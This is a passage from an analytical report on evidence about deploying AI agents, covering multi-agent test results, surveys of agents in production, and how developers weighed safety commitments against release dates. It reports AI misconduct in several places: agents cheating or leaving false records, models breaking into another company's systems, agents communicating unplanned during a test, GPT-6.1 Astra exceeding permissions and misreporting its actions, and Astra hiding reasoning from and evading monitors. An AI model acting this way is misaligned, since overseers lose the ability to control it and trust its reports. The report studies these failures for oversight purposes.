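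Cemri and colleagues published an earlier set of such categories, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups: poorly specified tasks, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

Some of the six would show up in tests of a single agent if the testers knew what to look for. A test with the right chart would expose the misreading, and a test with the fraudsters' wording would expose the blind spot. In the games console example, though, ordering more stock and raising prices are both sensible responses to a surge in demand, so only a test with both agents running would reveal the problem.

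### Tests on late-2026 models

Newer models still do worse in groups on some tasks, even when each agent could easily handle its own part. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. In one test, agents working for different researchers shared an overnight computing budget. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single coordinator and 30% as a team. As teams of GPT-5.6-sol grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

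In another test, agents had to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, a single GPT-5.6-sol agent succeeded 93% of the time and a team 57%. When all the facts arrived in one call, the rates were 97% and 93%. In 80% of the cases where teams of Claude Opus 5 failed to book a patient in time, at least one agent had all the facts about the patient's urgency by the end, so missing information wasn't always the cause.

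A few extra instructions, such as to finish the booking before ending the call, raised those teams' success rate from 71% to 95%. A single coordinator without the instructions succeeded 84% of the time. So some group failures are easy to fix, but the operator has to run the group to find out which instructions are missing. These agents also served people who wanted different things, which makes cooperation harder than it would be for the furniture maker's agents.

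Where a single agent is already very good, a team may add little except false alarms. *The More the Better?* (2026) compares single agents with teams on reviewing financial documents. With three weaker models, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the well-hidden defects than the single agent did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught every defect alone, while its team missed two and raised 15 more false alarms. This fits the idea that groups help less as single agents improve. A checking agent that blocks good orders could do the furniture maker real harm.

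Agents can also fail to work as a team. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a team of Claude Opus 4.7 agents with minimal guidance did no better than one agent, because the lead agent almost never delegated work.

Teams have also clearly succeeded in some tests. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents and a single agent each had $300 to speed up a piece of software. The team made it 2.13 times as fast, and the single agent made it 1.65 times as fast. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams of a cheap model, Qwen3.8-27B, with five GPT-5.6-sol agents at the same total price. The Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks.

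That last result is about capability more than reliability. It counts the best of several attempts, which gives a system whose results vary a lot an advantage over a consistent one. Counting only the best attempt makes sense for a mathematical proof or a faster program, because someone can compare the attempts and discard the rest. It doesn't make sense for a task like paying a refund, which a company can't do eight times in order to pick the best attempt.

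Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, come closest to testing whether good single agents are good group members. They gave 19 models tasks to do with teammates, and scored each model only on the tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts. Every model passed most tasks when its teammates behaved well. When a teammate caused a problem, such as withholding a fact or pushing for an unsafe shortcut, scores fell by 20 to 47 percentage points.

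The leading models resisted unsafe shortcuts at least 93% of the time. They were less dependable when they had to take over from a weaker model that had cheated or left a false record, find the problem, repair it and tell the team. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98% of these takeover tests, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Claude Opus 5.5 64%. An agent that checks others' work needs this skill. Models that resisted one bad teammate approved more unsafe actions in larger teams.

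The drop in scores suggests that an agent's solo success is a decent guide to its behavior in a group until something goes wrong. Every test included a deliberate problem, so the drop doesn't show how often ordinary groups fail.

These studies can't show whether the gap between single agents and groups has narrowed, because they use different tasks from Kim and colleagues'. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, more capable models were generally better teammates, and the top scorer, Gemini 4 Argon, also lost the least when a teammate caused trouble. This gives some reason to expect improvement, but models with nearly the same general ability differed by up to 11 points as teammates, and none came close to a perfect score.

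### What to test on the group itself

Single-agent tests reveal faults that an agent will take into any group, and they can also give a rough forecast for a simple arrangement such as a vote. Tunctürk and colleagues' method used the three models' separate results to predict that the vote would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time. That range overlaps with the 1.2% to 5.0% they estimated from the votes themselves.

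For more complicated groups, it helps to measure how each agent responds to bad input. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six kinds of group and recorded how much each agent's output changed when its input did. They combined these measurements along the paths that messages take to predict how badly errors would affect the final answer in different situations. The predicted ranking of situations had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. Giving extra evidence to the agent their method identified as weakest raised the group's accuracy by an average of 19 points, compared with giving none.

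So learning about individual agents can make a group better. However, Yu and colleagues measured the agents while they were working inside the group, and an ordinary record of solo success wouldn't contain those measurements. The study also tested only Qwen models, mainly on answering questions.

To find out whether its checking agent will catch plausible but wrong orders, the furniture maker has to plant some and count both how many get through and how many good orders the checker blocks. It should also see what happens when one agent is slow or missing, and compare the group with its best single agent on the same orders and budget.

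Reid and colleagues recommend testing first in a simulation of all the agents, set up exactly as they will run in practice, because even rewording an agent's instructions can change how the group behaves. Because simulations leave things out, the researchers suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If a simulated group fails 1% of the time and the factor is three, the operator should plan for 3%. They also warn that close human supervision during a pilot can hide problems that appear once supervision is reduced.

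None of this helps with groups that nobody planned. Wu and colleagues note, for instance, that OpenAI agents found a way to communicate with one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026.

The evidence therefore supports only part of the first assumption behind simple-first deployment. Time spent on a single agent can remove that agent's own faults, but it is little evidence of whether other agents will catch or enlarge the errors that remain. The furniture maker can test the group while the purchasing agent handles real orders alone, by running all three agents on copies of those orders with the payment agent unable to pay anyone.

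## Surveys and audits of agents in use

Researchers have studied how carefully organisations run their agents by interviewing engineers, reviewing suppliers' documentation and analysing usage records. Consulting firms and governments have also surveyed thousands of businesses. Nearly all of this evidence concerns single agents, since few organisations yet connect several on purpose.

### What engineers report

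Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. The main results cover only the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in pilots with real users.

Most of these agents had little autonomy. About 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 teams interviewed, engineers had set the order of the tasks in advance. One such agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. It can decide how to proceed only within each stage. Other teams gave their agents read-only access, or released them to their own staff first, because mistakes there would do less harm and experts could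 catch them.

Technical performance, a category that includes reliability, was the top challenge for 38% of those surveyed, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. It is unclear why so few chose governance. Engineers may leave it to another department, or tight limits on the agents may have made it easy. A lack of sensitive data does not explain the low figure, because 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

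Testing was weaker than the limits on autonomy. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no standard set of tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, expert judgement and comparisons between versions. Many teams would have to build a test that counts errors before they could set a gate like the furniture maker's 1,000 orders without a serious error. Test results can also go out of date when a model is upgraded. One team had to keep old models running alongside new ones because upgrades could break its agents.

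These results probably make the industry look better than it is. Pan and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and through events for people who build agents, and a company with a careless deployment has little reason to discuss it with researchers. The results also leave out agents that companies had already withdrawn. Only 60 people answered the question about steps, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

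A smaller study found similar caution in software engineering, where agents are most common. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed their practices on a six-level maturity scale. Agents in production reached only levels 1 to 3, though people at four companies described experiments with more advanced ones.

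### What suppliers disclose

An organisation that buys an agent depends partly on its supplier's safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what suppliers had made public about 30 leading agent products by the end of 2025. It found no results from the supplier's own safety tests for 25 of the products, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, rather than the model inside it. A report on the model alone leaves out the agent's tools, memory and permissions, which can allow a model's error to cause harm such as a wrong payment.

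Controls were more common but far from universal. Suppliers of 20 products documented a way to pause or stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues found no such documentation for four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), although their agents can act on their own. On some business platforms, a customer's only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve products either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users who had reached a limit.

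The Index can't show how many agents went on sale untested, because suppliers may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues worked from public information, didn't test the products, and received substantive replies from suppliers on only four of the 30 entries. Much of the missing information isn't specific to safety, since suppliers published capability benchmarks for only nine products. Still, the Index shows that most buyers must get test results privately, do the testing themselves or take the supplier's word.

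It can also be unclear whether the company that sells an agent or the company that uses it is responsible for what it does. HubSpot's Breeze agents need approval for their actions by default, but those that start automatically, for example when a database changes, can act without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use customers will make of an agent, and customers can't inspect the model.

### How closely users watch

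Developers can see what users actually do, which interviews miss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its Claude models. Claude classified the actions, so the results are approximate. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. A person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex.

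Anthropic also studied Claude Code, its coding agent, which at that time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving every action to watching for trouble. That may be right, but some rise in interruptions would be expected even if nobody watched more closely, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten.

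Later figures make approvals look less reassuring. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most requests were presumably harmless, so a high approval rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

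The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than an owner would. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands and became the default on several of its subscription plans in August 2026. Still, the drop over a session is what one would expect if people got used to clicking "yes". Users objected much more often when Claude Code showed them a whole plan, rejecting 39% of those. The furniture maker might get more useful review from its staff by asking them to approve each finished order rather than every database query along the way.

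Users are giving agents bigger jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, analysed use of Codex, OpenAI's coding and office agent, whose weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of individual users who gave it at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran at least three agents at once. One person has to monitor all of those agents, though they may not form a multi-agent system.

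OpenAI employs or pays everyone who worked on that study, and Codex users are more enthusiastic about agents than most people. Among people who used ChatGPT or Codex, 17.3% of those with business accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with less than 1% of those with personal accounts.

### What businesses tell surveyors

The most widely quoted governance figure comes from Deloitte, which surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* report of January 2026. *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (Business Standard, 2026) describes a survey by the technology services company Infosys and the advisory firm HfS Research. Staufer and colleagues cite an earlier survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports on one by the investment firm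 Georgian and the research firm NewtonX. *AI Adoption Research*, a study for the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is the only one of the five from a government.

| Survey | Who answered | Use of agents | Governance or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, mid-2025 | 1,993 companies | 62% at least experimenting | |
| Deloitte, January 2026 | Leaders involved in AI programmes in 24 countries | 74% expect at least moderate use by 2027 | 21% have a mature model for governing agents |
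| Infosys and HfS, 2026 | 500 enterprises | 16% have deployed agents across the enterprise | 16% say their cybersecurity could readily handle threats specific to agents |
| Georgian and NewtonX, 2026 | Executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies | 44% have adopted agents | |
| DSIT, early 2025 | 3,500 UK businesses with at least five staff | About 1% use agents | 84% of those using any AI have people check at least some of it |

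Survey estimates of the share using agents range from 1% to 62%, mainly because the surveys asked different people about different things. McKinsey counted experiments as use. Deloitte surveyed only people who work on AI programmes, so it missed companies without one. DSIT surveyed businesses of all kinds and weighted the answers to match the economy, but it conducted its interviews between February and May 2025, before many current agents existed. The 1% figure comes from multiplying the 16% of businesses that used AI by the 7% of those that used agents.

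Newer official statistics give a better picture of AI use in general, but not of agent use. Britain's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and only 10% of those used it extensively. It notes that a survey of senior executives put the share of UK firms using AI at 71%. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in a business function around the start of 2026. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at 19.2%. About 28% of those users, or roughly 5% of all Canadian businesses, had "virtual agents or chat bots", a category that mixes agents with ordinary chatbots.

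None of these offices measures how companies govern agents, so there is no official figure to compare with Deloitte's 21%. Deloitte says mature governance includes clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and a record of their actions, which is close to the basic governance that cyber agencies recommend. However, its summary doesn't include the questionnaire's definition of "mature", and managers may judge their own companies generously or harshly. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance and Infosys builds AI systems for clients, so both gain if companies decide they need help.

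In the survey, 74% of companies expected to be using agents by 2027, and 21% had mature controls for them at the time. Because the 74% is a forecast, these figures don't show that half of companies are already running agents they can't control. If the forecast held and no company improved its governance, at least 53% would be using agents without mature controls by 2027, but some companies will improve and others won't adopt agents as soon as they expect.

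### Outrun, or on a short lead?

Deloitte warns against deploying agents widely before the controls exist, which implies that companies are adopting agents faster than they are developing governance for them. The Infosys and HfS report suggests instead that companies know their controls are weak and restrict their agents accordingly. Almost 60% of the enterprises it surveyed said their most advanced agents did only simple, rules-based tasks, and just 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. The report attributes this caution to gaps in governance, data access and accountability. Executives who spoke to Business Standard in September 2026 also described limiting what agents could do and which systems they could reach.

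This second explanation fits ordinary business agents better. Weak monitoring matters less when an employee reads an agent's draft report before acting on it, and the engineers Pan and colleagues interviewed had mostly built agents of that kind. A company without mature governance hasn't necessarily deployed too early by its own standards. If its agent can only suggest refunds, the company may reasonably decide to add real-time monitoring later.

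Coding agents look more like a case of adoption outpacing safeguards. Users are giving them longer jobs, and many have switched off permission checks. Much of this work is easy to reverse because programmers keep earlier versions of their code, but a deleted customer database may be impossible to recover.

The reassuring explanation also has a weakness, because close supervision usually consists of a person checking the agent's work. If reviewers at a bank come to approve that work as automatically as Anthropic's testers did, an agent that a survey counts as supervised may hardly be supervised. Surveys would be much more informative if they measured how often reviewers had rejected the agent's work and how many planted errors they had caught, rather than whether a reviewer existed.

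### Gartner's forecast

In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. It also accused many suppliers of "agent washing", or relabelling chatbots and older automation as agents. Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, and its announcement didn't explain how it arrived at the 40% figure.

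The deadline is still a year away, and nobody appears to have published a count of cancelled agent projects, so the forecast is untested. Total use can rise while many projects end, so the rapid growth of tools like Codex doesn't refute the forecast. A 40% cancellation rate would not be unusual for AI. In a 2025 survey by S&P Global, the average company had scrapped 46% of its AI pilots before they reached production.

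Even an accurate count of ended projects would be ambiguous evidence about safety. Gartner's total would include a refund pilot that a company ended because the agent failed its tests, as a gate requires, and a refund agent that a company withdrew too late, after thousands of bad refunds. It would also include projects that cost too much. To provide evidence about early deployment, the count would have to record why each project ended and whether the agent was already handling real cases.

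### Competition and failures

DSIT's follow-up interviews with 100 businesses contain some evidence of competitive pressure. Many of the companies that had adopted AI gave staying competitive as their main reason, and one called it "imperative to survival". They also tended to believe that most businesses were already using AI, although the survey put the figure at 16%. Some of the pressure therefore came from mistaken beliefs about rivals, and better statistics might relieve it.

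In the survey itself, 65% of current and prospective users gave efficiency or productivity as a reason for adopting or expanding AI, making it the most common reason. The two answers are compatible, since a company may want efficiency because its rivals are becoming more efficient. But both concern AI in general, and a company can adopt AI because of its rivals without skipping any safeguards.

Surveyors would need to ask different questions to find out whether competition causes the gap. They could ask for the dates needed to tell whether each agent went live too early, then compare companies whose rivals had adopted agents with companies whose rivals hadn't. This would give only a first estimate, because industries also differ in other ways. A better method, adapted from Hill and Stein's survey of structural biologists, would be to show managers the same unfinished agent and tell a random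 half of them that a competitor was about to launch.

It is hard to tell from surveys whether better-governed companies have fewer failures, because good monitoring finds more of them. Suppose one company's agents make 10 serious errors a year and it catches 8, while another company's agents make 20 and it catches 4. A survey of known errors would show the safer company with twice as many. Well-governed companies may also trust their agents with riskier work, which would make their record look even worse.

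Researchers could avoid the first problem by planting the same errors at both companies and counting how many each catches, or by using records that don't depend on the company's own monitoring, such as customer complaints and insurance claims. To deal with the second, they would have to compare agents that do the same job with the same permissions.

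## What AI companies did when safety work and release dates conflicted

Surveys rarely show why an organisation deployed an agent when it did. Some decisions by AI developers are easier to trace because the companies wrote down in advance what they would do if safety work fell behind, and later had to decide whether to follow through. Like case reports in medicine, these decisions show what can happen but not how often it does, and companies may be less likely to disclose cases in which they neglected safety work.

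### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required a matching set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, such as being able to help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before those safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research institute GovAI.

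The promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, let it do so whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

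### What version 3.0 removed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contains the promise to pause. The company still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals do. Stronger protections are now recommendations for the whole industry. These include security good enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding.

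Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives competition as the main reason against one developer pausing alone. It argues that if others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

This is probably the most direct evidence that competition has weakened a developer's safety commitments, because Anthropic itself gives competition as the reason. But Anthropic changed a promise without removing any safeguard it was using, and it wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

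Competition also explains only part of the change. In the post that introduced the new version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also wrote that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might never manage some of the safeguards alone. A company with no rivals would also have had trouble with ambiguous tests and with safeguards that may be too difficult for one company.

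Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more favorably. They think dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, partly because breaking a public promise would have drawn criticism and perhaps attention from regulators. A real pause would also have been convincing evidence that the danger was serious. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. If it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, together with the new risk reports, though Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the reports.

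### Gates that move

Anthropic has changed its rules several times at about the moment when they would have cost it something. The history of the policy published by Anthropic (2026) includes three examples:

- In its first year, the company finished a round of safety tests three days after its own three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the deadline to six months.
- In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It brought that standard into force for its models in the same month.
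- On 10 February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Reaching that threshold would have obliged it to explain in writing how it had dealt with the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the obligation.

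Anthropic had a respectable reason each time. Rushed tests are worse, and it published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 although its policy didn't require one. It also disclosed all of these changes itself, which a company trying to hide something would be unlikely to do. Still, a safety requirement is much weaker if the company that has to meet it can also change it. The furniture maker has the same problem. If it requires 1,000 orders without a serious error before it connects the payment agent, an impatient manager can respond to a serious error at order 900 by deciding that it wasn't serious.

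### What the rules say about rivals

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic described what it would do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no rival is close. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead.
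- Every rival with such a model can show that its risks are contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.
- A rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The appendix does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, the case where models of racing predict the most damage. The rest of it is quite similar to the mutual pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which depends on firms being able to see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

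Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by the summer of 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three situations and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in others. The new wording doesn't oblige it to pause in those other situations.

The definition of "highly capable" has also changed. It now covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, as well as an observed or expected doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to AI doing the research. In November 2026 Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Whether the appendix required it to slow down then depended on whether it had a clear lead over its rivals. Anthropic would have struggled to show one, because Amodei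 describes American developers as rarely more than a few months apart.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, where it wrote that its adoption of the safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

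OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of the three because they require it to remain safer than a careless rival. But being safer than the least careful company in the industry is a low standard, and each further careless release could lower it again. The clause may also change soon, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

### Five delays

Written rules matter only if they affect what companies do. The table lists five occasions when a developer held back a model or a training run.

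| Model | Trigger | What the company held back | How long | Work done meanwhile | What rivals did | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Doubts about its safety, and fear of starting a race | Release | About six months | Anthropic has given few details | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | A leap in hacking ability | General release | About two months, until a safer version came out | Selected organisations used it to secure their software | OpenAI rated a model of its own Critical for hacking on 1 September | |
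| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking ability | Release and some development | 27 days from warning to release | Tighter isolation, more monitoring, training to refuse harmful requests | Anthropic said that it did not need to pause | About half as many serious flags as its predecessor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Poor results in two safety tests | Release, due in October | For good | OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November | Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier | Worse than its predecessor in both tests |
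| Anthropic's next model (November 2026) | A decision to require a higher standard | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks, to January | Work on security and alignment | Too early to know | None yet |

In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei was asked what he would tell a cynic who thought Anthropic's talk of a mission was marketing. He replied that the company had held back the first Claude because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to "kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the race began anyway. If Amodei's account is right, one company's restraint delayed the race by a few months at most, which is roughly what the race models would predict.

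Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, starting with organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn described that release as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

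The danger seems to have been at least partly real. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them. OpenAI had a comparably worrying model four months later, so defenders had little time to prepare.

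### What OpenAI did with Astra

The most detailed case is OpenAI's Astra model. After its models broke into another company's systems during a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

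OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and described the new protections, which included isolated training environments, wider monitoring and a limit on who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI had restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August, once new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. It released Astra on 3 September.

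OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in several tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, and Sol refused 59%. Researchers also gave both models very hard or impossible hacking problems, with the models' usual safeguards against hacking switched off, and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's own use of its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

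These are good results, but they don't show what the delay achieved, because Sol and Astra are different models. Some of Astra's improvements came from changes to its pretraining data, which OpenAI had presumably made long before August. To measure the effect of the delay, OpenAI would have to run the same tests on the 7 August and 3 September versions of Astra. It would also have to say when it had planned to release the model, because the 27 days might have postponed the launch by a month or hardly at all.

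The drop in flags is also hard to interpret because OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when researchers told it to. If the flags in the simulation came partly from reading that reasoning, the monitors may have missed more, which would explain some of the drop. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since Astra also behaved better in OpenAI's other tests, where researchers looked directly at what it did.

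OpenAI's framework calls for stronger safeguards on a Critical model during development as well as at release. But a developer learns that a model is Critical only by testing it, and by then staff may already be using it. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before any internal use. A test just before launch can prevent a model from being sold too early, but it comes too late to prevent early internal use.

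### The disagreement in August

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed openly that month about whether anyone needed to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* describes both positions.

OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models because of safety concerns. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had always intended to act if it felt that "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". He also told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against the goals their developers intended.

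A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models didn't require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards the report described. It argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary, and that its commitment to developing AI safely hadn't changed.

Both companies could have been right, since they had different models and different safeguards. But each was judging itself, and nobody had published results from the same tests on both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later concluded in its November review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. This gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's self-assessment, at least on that point, but it doesn't show that the company's safeguards failed.

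OpenAI's decision may have helped it compete for staff, even if it sacrificed some commercial advantage for safety. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety or ethics. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If so, competition for staff pushed OpenAI towards caution despite the pressure to compete for customers. Amodei similarly argues that companies adopt good practices because job candidates like them.

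### The model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case of restraint. The company had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at completing tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

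OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) attributes this explanation to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety.

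Both are ordinary requirements for an agent. The furniture maker would care a great deal whether its payment agent paid only approved invoices and truthfully reported which ones it had paid. Here OpenAI also gave up a finished or nearly finished product with a launch date, whereas it is hard to tell how much later GPT-6 Astra came out because of its delay.

Skipping the upgrade was a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than four weeks and the company had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only the week before. The decision would have been much harder if a rival had just overtaken OpenAI.

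### Six weeks or three days?

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if its safety progress was unsatisfactory in January. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are so close together.

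In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic has delayed one stage of work on one model while the rest of its research continues.

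Amodei compares the delay with a company's lead over its rivals, and six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Lifland estimates how much extra time the delay gives the world before AI becomes dangerous. If Lifland's estimate is right, the delay barely slowed Anthropic down, so it probably shortened the company's lead by much less than six weeks.

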